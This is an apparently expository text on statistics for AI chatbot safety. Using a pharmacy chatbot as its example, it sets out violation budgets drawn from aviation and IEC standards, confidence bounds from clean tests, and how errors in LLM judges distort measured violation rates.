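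Engineers in other industries face the same problem. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator on certifying airliners, warns that calculations often assume failures are independent when that independence "may not exist in the practical sense". IEC (1997), a draft safety standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, says safeguards can be treated as independent only if they work in totally different ways, use different types of equipment, and share no operating, maintenance or test procedures and no parts or services whose failure could disable them all. Otherwise, engineers have to show by analysis that a joint failure is sufficiently unlikely. A chatbot and a checker built on the same language model would fail most of the conditions for independence.

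### Agents and units

An agent may take hundreds of steps to complete one task, and any step can be a violation. If each step independently has probability *q* of being a violation, a run of *k* steps contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. Suppose an agent that handles refunds takes 200 steps per run, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a forbidden action. About 0.2% of runs will contain a violation, which is about 20 runs a day if the agent does 10,000 runs a day.

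Steps in the same run are seldom independent. An agent that opens the wrong customer's account at step 10 may go on to change the address, cancel an order and send a refund from it. When violations cluster like this, fewer runs contain one than the formula predicts for the same rate per step, but each run that does causes more damage.

A rate is therefore useful only if its unit is stated, such as per message or per customer. Suppose 50,000 customers each send the pharmacy's chatbot 20 messages a month, and 1 in 100,000 answers is a violation. The month's million messages then produce ten violations. Each customer has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of receiving at least one, and multiplying that rate by 50,000 customers also gives ten. A manager who multiplied the rate per customer by the number of messages would expect 200 violations.

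### From a budget back to a rate

A deployer can also start with a violation budget, which is the number of violations it is prepared to accept in a stated period, and work backwards:

affordable rate = violation budget / volume

Every output must respect the limit, but the pharmacy can't be sure of zero violations as long as it lets a language model write answers freely. It therefore has to set a budget for violations by deciding how much risk would be too much to keep the service running. The budget doesn't make any violation acceptable to the customer who receives it.

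Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider a deployer whose system handles ten requests a second and who can tolerate one forbidden response a year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the tolerable rate is about one in 315 million requests, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁹. They round this to 10⁻⁹, which is about three times as strict. They also apply this limit to each forbidden response separately, so the total probability over all forbidden responses could be higher.

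At the exact rate, the deployer expects one violation a year and has a 63% chance of at least one, assuming independence. If "one a year" means that a violation should be exceptional, the rate must be lower. A 95% chance of a year with no violations requires a rate of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, about a twentieth of the exact rate. A deployer should therefore decide whether its budget is an average count or a probability of having no violations. Either rate would be very hard to confirm by ordinary testing, since confirming even the looser one at 95% confidence takes nearly a billion outputs without a violation.

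The acceptable violation rate also depends on how fast the service grows. If traffic rises tenfold, the same rate produces ten times as many violations, so the rate must fall to a tenth of its old value to stay within the same budget.

Violations also differ in severity. The pharmacy might regard a stated dose of 110 mg as far less serious than one of 1,000 mg, although both break the legal limit. It could give each violation points according to its severity and budget for the total. Suppose a dose slightly over the limit counts as 1 point, a tenfold overdose counts as 100, and the budget is 200 points a year. A chatbot would use exactly 200 points with 100 slight violations and one tenfold overdose, or with two tenfold overdoses and no slight violations. The pharmacy could therefore stay within budget despite an extra dangerous answer by eliminating mild violations, which resembles the safety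 compensation that Peng and colleagues found in training. A separate ceiling for each grade of severity prevents this trade-off.

### The aviation figure

The FAA grades aircraft failure conditions by the severity of their effects, and the maximum allowable probability falls by a factor of 100 with each more severe grade.

| Grade | Typical effect on passengers | Highest allowable probability per flight hour |
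|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

These are orders of magnitude. In the two most serious grades, a calculated figure up to three times the ceiling can still count as compliant.

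The 10⁻⁹ figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly 10% of them came from the aircraft's systems. That gave a limit of one per ten million hours for all system failures together. Checking every hazard against a collective limit was laborious, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion hours.

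The pharmacy could derive its own figure in the same way. Suppose it decides to tolerate ten serious medication errors a year from all causes, including its staff, and allots one of them to the chatbot. It lists ten ways the chatbot could cause such an error, such as an illegal dose or a missed interaction between two medicines, and allows each 0.1 errors a year. At 12 million answers a year, the maximum rate for each is about 8 × 10⁻⁹ per answer. If there turn out to be 50 ways instead of ten, and each causes errors at its limit, the chatbot will cause five serious errors a year instead of one.

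The Concorde calculation depends on a similar guess. The aviation limit also allows more accidents in total than "one in a billion" suggests. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours. Over those hours, a single failure condition right at the limit would be expected to cause 0.09 accidents, and 100 such conditions, nine.

The FAA requires more than a low failure probability. It states that the figures aren't goals for the accident rate, and that meeting 10⁻⁹ isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. Designers must also assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however improbable, and ensure that no such failure is catastrophic. Under this rule, the pharmacy would need something between the model and the customer to catch a "200" sampled instead of "100", even if that mistake were very unlikely.

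### Safety levels for industrial equipment

IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety equipment, covers devices such as a chemical plant's emergency shutdown system. Its 1997 draft defines four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. It limits the chance of failing when needed for equipment that acts only occasionally, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for equipment that works often or continuously.

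| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The pharmacy's checking program matters only when the chatbot has proposed an illegal dose, so the chance of failing when needed is a natural measure for it. Suppose the chatbot proposes an illegal dose in 1 of 100,000 answers, or 120 times a year, and the pharmacy's budget allows one missed illegal dose a year. The checker can then miss at most 1 in 120, or 0.8%, which is in the range for level 2. Meeting that rate wouldn't be enough to qualify the checker for level 2, since the standard also has requirements for how engineers design and build equipment.

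The second edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) doesn't say which level a particular safety function needs. It does bar anyone from claiming that a single system has fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or fewer than 10⁻⁵ per demand if it acts only on demand, because the IEC considers these the best rates that relatively complex systems can achieve at present. *Control systems*, from Britain's safety regulator, the HSE, repeats the hourly limit and recommends simple technical solutions over complex ones. For the pharmacy, a short program that reads the dose and compares it with the legal maximum would be easier to trust than a second language model, at least where answers follow a fixed format.

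According to the 1997 draft, engineers can predict how often hardware will wear out or break at random, but they can't in general predict failures caused by mistakes in design or software, which the IEC calls systematic. For systematic failures, the standard prescribes careful methods of work. Under the 2010 edition, a developer who meets all the standard's requirements can claim to have achieved the target figure, even though nobody has measured the risk of systematic failures.

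A language model has both kinds of failure. Sampling an unlikely token is random, and testers can estimate its probability by repeating the prompt. A wrong dose learned from a faulty document is closer to a design mistake, since it will recur whenever a customer asks about that medicine. Testers will find it only if they ask about that medicine too.

### What the EU asks of AI developers

In July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described its safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. It would therefore apply to the pharmacy's model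 supplier, if the supplier has signed, but not to the pharmacy.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, which broadly means a large-scale risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical". For each risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It may add other measures, such as how inclined the model is to cause harm. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that is justified. If tiers don't suit a risk, the signatory may use other criteria, unless the risk is one that the code itself specifies.

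The company must also leave a safety margin that allows for tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and users who get around the safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must not proceed. It has to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

These rules set no maximum violation rate. A developer could satisfy them with a criterion such as "the model gives no substantial help to a novice building a biological weapon", without saying how many harmful answers a year it would tolerate. Measuring capability makes sense for such a risk, because a model that doesn't know how to build the weapon can't explain it, however often somebody asks. It is less useful for illegal doses or leaked addresses, because almost any model can produce them and the risk depends on how often it does.

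### Should the budget be a number?

The main advantage of a numerical budget is that the deployer has to take volume into account. "Violations are extremely rare" sounds equally reassuring at a thousand answers a month and at a billion. With a budget of one violation a year, the pharmacy can work out what rate it needs, how strict its checker must be and when growing traffic has made the old rate inadequate. Outsiders can also object to a definite number more easily than to a promise of safety so vague that it is hard to break.

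Comparisons between industries are much less reliable. The chatbot in Emde and colleagues' example produces one violation a year, or about 3 per billion answers, which looks close to the aviation limit for catastrophes. But that is also about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ violations per hour of service, more than ten times too high for even the lowest IEC level. If each answer occupies one customer for a minute, the rate is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ per customer-hour, perhaps the closest equivalent to a rate per flight hour for a single aircraft. A company could pick the most flattering of these three rates for the same system, so it should also publish the expected number of violations. The harm differs too, since one illegal dose may hurt nobody while a catastrophic failure kills many people.

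A calculated probability can also look more certain than it is. The FAA says that its calculations should supplement engineering judgment, and asks for extra caution where designers can't validate their assumptions. It couldn't work out how likely different kinds of emergency evacuation were, so it exempts certain evacuation equipment from the probability rules and accepts particular design features or reliability tests instead. It also doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Deliberate attacks on a chatbot are similarly hard to predict. Attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working, so last month's violation rate is a poor guide to next month's. A budget still makes sense for ordinary customers, whose questions change more slowly. For attackers, it would be more honest to report what the safeguards withstood than to calculate expected violations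 from made-up figures for the probability and number of attacks.

The hardest objection is that the deployer accepts a risk that other people bear. When the pharmacy decides that it can tolerate one leaked address a year, the person harmed may never have used the chatbot. Even among customers, an overall budget can hide an unfair share of the risk. If the one risky prompt in 1,000 is a question that only kidney patients ask, they bear all of the risk, however low the average is. The pharmacy could set a separate ceiling for such groups and ask them what they would accept. The EU code lists surveys and community consultations among the ways to learn how a model affects people, including vulnerable groups, though it doesn't give those people a veto. Some harms need no budget. If the chatbot has no access to other customers' addresses, and the model never saw them in training, it can't reveal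 them.

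## How many clean tests does it take to bound a rare rate?

To compare its chatbot with a violation budget, the pharmacy first has to estimate the violation rate from tests. Suppose it draws 1,000 prompts at random from its traffic, samples one output for each, and the judge finds no illegal dose. The observed rate is zero, but a chatbot that states an illegal dose in 1 of 10,000 answers would pass this test about nine times out of ten. The pharmacy can still work out how high the true rate could plausibly be.

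### The bound after a clean test

If the true rate is *r* and the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* of them are clean is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the smaller this chance. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which the chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.299%. Statisticians approximate the bound as 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *r*, the logarithm of 1 − *r* is about −*r*. At a million answers a month, a bound of 0.3% still allows for 3,000 illegal doses.

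The 95% means that if the pharmacy repeated the whole test many times, the bound would lie above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this chatbot's rate is below 0.3%, because that chance also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

The same formula gives the number of clean tests needed to rule out a given rate.

| Rate to rule out | Clean tests needed (95% confidence) | Time at ten tests a second |
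|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 3.5 days |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 9.5 years |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to eight widely used sets of safety tests. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 harmful requests, so a clean run gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance of a clean run, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 95% chance. Seven of the eight sets are large enough for a clean run to rule out a rate of 1 in 100. For rarer harms, Kaur wants developers to publish the bound instead of reporting that they saw no harmful outputs.

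Every bound also applies only to prompts like those tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and another test set with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries.

### When a violation turns up

If one of the *n* tests is a violation, the bound becomes the rate at which the chance of seeing at most one has fallen to 5%:

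(1 − *r*)ⁿ + *n* × *r* × (1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For large *n* the solution is about 4.7/*n*, so a single violation raises the bound by more than half.

| Violations seen | 95% upper bound | Tests needed to rule out 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 4 | 9.2/*n* | 91,500 |

The pharmacy should fix the number of tests in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks. Suppose it plans 30,000 tests, but when one violation appears, it runs another 17,400 and declares success if those are clean. A chatbot with a true violation rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass 7.6% of the time under this plan instead of 5%, because the extra tests give it a second chance to pass.

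Repairing the chatbot after the violation resets the count of clean tests to zero, because the earlier tests were of a different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the repaired software for a long time.

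### Exact intervals and ordinary error bars

These bounds are special cases of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which works for any number of violations. Its upper end is the rate at which seeing so few violations would be improbable, and its lower end is the rate at which seeing so many would be improbable. Statisticians call it exact because it uses binomial probabilities without approximating them. It is conservative, so a 95% interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time.

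Most error bars on benchmark scores instead rely on the normal distribution. They take the observed rate *p̂* and add and subtract 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). When there are no violations, *p̂* is zero and so is the width of the error bar, whether the tester ran ten tests or ten million. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) proves that a valid bound needs some margin even when the sample shows no variation. Its proof compares two sources of data, one within a safety limit and one beyond it, that can both produce the same run of identical results.

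Ordinary error bars are also poor when a test finds a few violations. For *PresenceBench* (2026), human raters checked 360 cases against a minimum safety standard, and Anthropic's Claude failed 3 of its 90. The exact 95% interval for that failure rate is 0.69% to 9.43%. The ordinary formula gives −0.4% to 7.0%, so its lower end is impossible and its upper end is too low.

Some valid bounds require more tests than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality, which is popular in machine learning, works for any score between 0 and 1, but its margin doesn't shrink when the rate is low. In a simulation with a true rate of 10% and 200 trials, *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) reports an average upper bound of 18.7% for Hoeffding and 14.3% for Clopper-Pearson. The gap is much wider for rare violations. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, Hoeffding's inequality requires about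 150 million clean tests instead of 30,000.

### No violations at one temperature, four at another

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sampled one model's responses to the same prompt at two temperatures. They saw no harmful outputs at 0.7 and four at 1.0, and computed a 99% Clopper-Pearson interval for each temperature. The lower end of the interval at 0.7 was zero, and more clean outputs would not change that. At 1.0 the interval jumped upwards whenever a harmful output appeared.

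Suppose such a result came from 1,000 outputs at each temperature. The interval would be 0 to 0.53% at the lower temperature and 0.07% to 1.3% at the higher one, so the two would overlap. Even if temperature had no effect, all four violations would occur at the higher temperature one time in 16. A real effect is plausible, since a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, but four violations are weak evidence of it. In any case, if the pharmacy tests its chatbot at 0.7, the resulting bound doesn't apply when the chatbot runs at 1.0.

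Nazeri and colleagues' intervals are two-sided, so they divide the permitted error between the two ends. A deployer with a violation budget cares only about the upper end and can use a one-sided bound, which puts all the permitted error there. For 1,000 clean tests, the upper limit is 0.30% with a one-sided 95% bound, 0.37% with a two-sided 95% interval and 0.53% with a two-sided 99% interval. Evaluators should state which they used, because the choice can nearly halve the upper limit for the same test results.

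Comparing two failure rates takes far more tests than bounding one. In *PresenceBench*, one way of instructing the models produced 6 failures in 72 cases and another produced 1 in 72, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### What repeated prompts cost

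The formulas assume independent tests, but several outputs for the same prompt are not independent. Suppose the pharmacy has only 100 test prompts and samples 100 outputs for each, or 10,000 in total. If none of the 100 prompts is risky, sampling more outputs for them won't reveal the risk in the prompts it left out.

The within-prompt correlation *ρ* measures how strongly outputs for one prompt go together. It is 0 if every prompt carries the same risk, and 1 if each prompt either always or never produces a violation. In general it equals the variance of *p*(*x*) across prompts divided by *r*(1 − *r*). With *m* outputs per prompt:

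effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

If *ρ* is 0.2, the pharmacy's effective sample size is 10,000 / 20.8, or about 480. Its 10,000 outputs are roughly as informative about the violation rate as 480 outputs, each from a different prompt.

The "uneven" model described earlier, with a 1 in 10 chance of a violation on one prompt in 1,000, has a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 and a *ρ* of about 0.1. A test with 100 outputs from each of 100 prompts would be clean 90% of the time, because 100 random prompts usually include no risky one. With one output from each of 10,000 prompts, only 37% of tests would be clean.

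Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, because the sample size comes from an approximation about variance and isn't a count of independent tests. The same objection applies to putting 480 into the rule of three, which gives a bound of 0.62%. The correct bound depends on how the risk varies between prompts. For a clean test of 100 prompts with 100 outputs each, the largest possible bound is 100 times the smallest.

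| Assumption about the risk | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Every prompt has the same risk | 0.03% |
| Risk follows a beta distribution, *ρ* = 0.2 | 0.22% |
| Some prompts share one high risk and the rest have none, *ρ* = 0.2 | 0.60% |
| No assumption | 3.0% |

The beta distribution in the second row is a standard model for probabilities that vary, and Kaur recommends it for repeated prompts. The last row is what the pharmacy would get from 100 prompts with one output each. The pharmacy can't estimate *ρ* from a clean test, because there are no violations to compare, so it would have to take the value from an earlier test that found some.

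Published results often leave out what readers need for this calculation. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a 2023 model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases where the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. But readers can't compute the share of bad responses, which is closer to what users experience, because Anthropic didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were bad.

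In the extreme case, where an expert sends 100 prompts and bases each on the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

### More prompts or more outputs per prompt?

If prompts are free, the best way to estimate the violation rate is to use a new prompt for every output. The pharmacy can come close to this if it may reuse logged questions from customers. New prompts are expensive when experts have to write them, and then a few outputs per prompt are worthwhile. The most efficient number is roughly:

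*m* = √((cost of a prompt / cost of an output) × (1 − *ρ*) / *ρ*)

Suppose an output costs one unit to generate and judge, a new prompt costs 20, and *ρ* is 0.2. The formula gives about nine outputs per prompt. With a budget of 10,000 units, the pharmacy can test 344 prompts with nine outputs each, for an effective sample size of about 1,190. One output per prompt would give 476, and 100 outputs per prompt would give about 400.

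Sampling many outputs per prompt makes sense when the question is about particular prompts. One clean output shows only that the prompt's violation probability is below 95%, while 10,000 clean outputs show that it is below 3 in 10,000, so Angell and colleagues took 10,000 samples for each harmful request. This design is better for a pharmacy worried about customers who keep retrying one dangerous question, but it is poor for estimating the rate over all traffic, because the 3.13 million outputs came from only 313 requests.

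### Can testing alone show a very low rate?

Reliability engineers faced these limits decades before modern chatbots. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A single copy would average 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

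Testing can take too long even when engineers try to save time by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. For one of them, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. They start from an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate and treats all values as equally likely. After a failure-free period *t*₀, the chance of surviving a further period *t* is:

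*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The software therefore has only an even chance of running for as long again without failing. By the same formula, after 30,000 clean tests the pharmacy has a 3% chance of getting through a month of a million answers without a violation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

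The best-known modern version concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

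*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's and other mileage estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact formula, and it matters little for the 8.8-billion-mile figure, which assumes about 96 deaths.

Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo has almost covered the distance. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports 271 million driverless miles and, by Waymo's own estimate, 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so this mileage is ample for judging the injury rate. It is enough for deaths only if there were none, since a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo also drove these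 miles while operating on public roads, whereas RAND asked what a company could show before release.

Chatbots are easier to test than aircraft or cars. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testers can measure very low rates in a system that rarely acts in service but can be run quickly in tests. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and at 1,000 tests a second, 3 billion tests take 35 days. It is harder to find billions of fresh prompts that resemble future traffic and a judge that labels every response correctly.

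### Starting with more than test results

A developer usually has some reason for confidence before testing begins. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, raises this objection to the RAND calculation and argues that nobody would build a self-driving car without extensive precautions. The writer and colleagues reworked the problem to include prior confidence and found that strong claims were still hard to prove and depended heavily on that confidence.

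Suppose the pharmacy's engineers are 90% sure that their design makes illegal doses impossible, and they expect a flawed design to produce one in every 1,000 answers. After 3,000 clean tests, the chance that the design is flawed falls from 10% to about 0.6%. But if a flawed design would produce an illegal dose only once in 100,000 answers, the same tests lower the chance only to 9.7%. The engineers therefore need good grounds both for the 90% and for believing that a flawed design would produce violations often.

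Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which an observer sees software run for a thousand hours without failing and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. Under one set of prior beliefs that supports this conclusion, the software already had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test, so the test raised the probability by only four percentage points.

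They also doubt that developers can justify strong prior beliefs. If a company's methods have produced ten products, all successful, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is 11/12, or about 92%. Mathematical proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

Adding a separate program that checks every dose can reduce the amount of testing more directly. Suppose the chatbot proposes an illegal dose in 1 of 1,000 answers. To get the overall rate below one in a million, the pharmacy must show that the checker misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 illegal doses, which takes 3,000 clean tests instead of 3 million. Collecting 3,000 illegal doses from the chatbot would take about 3 million answers, so the pharmacy has to write them by hand to reduce the testing. The result then depends on the checker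 doing at least as well on the chatbot's real mistakes as on the invented ones.

*Design for Validation* recommends designing a system so that its reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. Similarly, British nuclear guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini did not allow safety-critical software to be credited with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. About 30,000 clean tests can support the 1 in 10,000 figure.

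## What if the judge makes mistakes?

The bounds for clean tests assume that the judge labels every output correctly. Nobody can read three million answers, so the pharmacy will probably let a language model do most of the judging, and that model will sometimes flag a legal dose or overlook an illegal one. When violations are rare, even a very accurate judge can give a badly wrong violation rate.

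### False alarms can outnumber violations

A judge's sensitivity *s* is the share of violations that it flags. Its false positive rate *f* is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. If the true violation rate is *r*, violations make up *r* of all outputs and the judge flags *s* of them. Acceptable outputs make up 1 − *r*, and it flags *f* of those. Therefore:

measured rate = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

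Suppose 0.1% of answers contain an illegal dose, and the judge catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable answers. A million answers then contain 1,000 violations, of which the judge flags 900. It also flags 999 acceptable answers, so the measured rate is 0.19% and just over half the flags are false. The example comes from *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Pinterest monitors harmful posts. The table shows the same judge's results at other violation rates, per million outputs.

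| True rate | Violations flagged | False alarms | Measured rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 900 | 9.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 990 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 0.19% | 53% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 0.11% | 92% |
| 0.0001% | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.10% | 99.9% |

At a true rate of 1%, the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. At lower rates, false alarms outnumber misses. If the pharmacy improved its chatbot from one illegal dose in 10,000 answers to one in a million, the measured rate would fall only from 0.11% to 0.10%.

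Missed violations distort the estimate much less than false alarms do. A judge that catches 90% of violations can understate the rate by at most 10%, while false alarms can overstate it by any factor. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts to minimize false alarms while still catching enough violations.

### Correcting the measured rate

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

*r* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

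Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the pharmacy's example, it gives (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.1%, which is the true rate.

The correction matters most at low rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a language model that judged whether reviewers of scientific papers had made similar criticisms. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a false positive rate of 3.2%. The correction barely changed measured rates of around 20%, but the same formula would reduce a measured rate of 5% to about 2%.

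The pharmacy has to estimate *f*, and the estimate can be far off. Suppose people check the judge's work on 1,000 acceptable answers. If the true *f* is 0.1%, they should expect one false alarm, but there is a 37% chance they find none. They would then set *f* to zero and estimate the violation rate at 0.21%, twice its true value. There is also a 26% chance they find two or more. Their estimate of *f* would then be larger than the measured rate, and the estimated violation rate would be negative.

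Labeling more answers reduces the standard error, but slowly. To bring it down to a tenth of the true rate, people would have to label about 135,000 randomly chosen answers. Counting the violations in those answers would then give a slightly more precise estimate than using the judge.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a pass-or-fail test of a model that uses a judge. The test estimates *s* and *f* from a small set of human labels, then makes the pass mark stricter to allow for the uncertainty in both. The paper also derives the condition under which this test beats one that uses the human labels alone. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the chatbot's true rate is 0.05%. By the paper's condition, a judge with 90% sensitivity helps only if its false positive rate is below about 0.02%. That figure is rough because the condition relies on a normal approximation, which Feng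 and colleagues warn may be inaccurate for rare failures.

### When the corrected rate is below zero

Negative rates occur in practice. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four language models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, and counted a recommendation as a hallucination if it wasn't in the catalogue. This is hard to check automatically because a film may be listed under another title. A language model judged each recommendation by comparing it with eight similar catalogue entries. To test the judge, a person labelled 201 of the recommendations.

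For toys, the measured hallucination rates were 49 to 61%, and the Rogan-Gladen correction changed them to 44 to 65%. For films, the measured rates were only 0.6 to 2.7%, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The published error counts suggest that the false positive rate, *f*, caused this. The judge had wrongly flagged one of the 40 labelled films that were in the catalogue, which puts *f* at 2.5%, and three of the four models had measured rates below that. Without that one mistake, all four corrected rates would have been positive. Ravikumar instead attributes the negative rates to the scarcity of labelled hallucinations, since the person had found only three among the films.

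Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main results but also gave estimates based on the human labels. For films, the estimate was 1.2%, with an interval from 0.6% to 7.2%.

The audit also casts doubt on choosing a judge by its F1 score, as developers often do. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive labels that are right with the share of true positives it finds. Here a positive meant a title in the catalogue. A useless rule that accepts every title scored 0.782, while a rule that requires an exact match scored 0.656. Ravikumar instead picked the judge with the smallest net bias, the difference between the judge's rate and the person's rate on the same items. The chosen judge made 24 mistakes on the 201 items, but 16 went one way and 8 the other, so its overall rate was off by only four percentage points.

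However, a judge's mistakes may cancel out at one violation rate but not at another. The pharmacy's judge has almost no net bias when 1% of answers are violations, but its estimate is nearly double the true rate when 0.1% are. A developer who validates a judge on a test set with many violations could therefore see no bias and still publish a rate that is far too high.

### A judge that reports nothing

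A judge can also miss most faults. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check passed or failed each conversation, and people read the transcripts to see what it had missed. In one batch, they found nine recurring faults, and the check had caught two of them. Over several batches, it caught about 18% of such faults. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check passed all 100, although the reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

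The Rogan-Gladen formula can't usefully correct a measured rate of zero. It gives (0 − *f*) / (*s* − *f*), where *s* is the judge's sensitivity and *f* is its false-alarm rate, and this is zero or negative for any useful judge. If the check had failed 10% of conversations, a sensitivity of 20% and no false alarms would imply a true rate of 50%. Zhang and colleagues treat such figures as rough illustrations, because they hadn't measured *f* and they measured sensitivity on recurring faults instead of single conversations.

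Most of the failure came from how the developers had built the check. A language model scored 220 conversations and noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the customer's cart or with confirming the order. But the scoring form had headings only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and the model marked 113 of the 114 under brand voice. It also used brand voice for conversations in which a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The pass-or-fail check didn't use the scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

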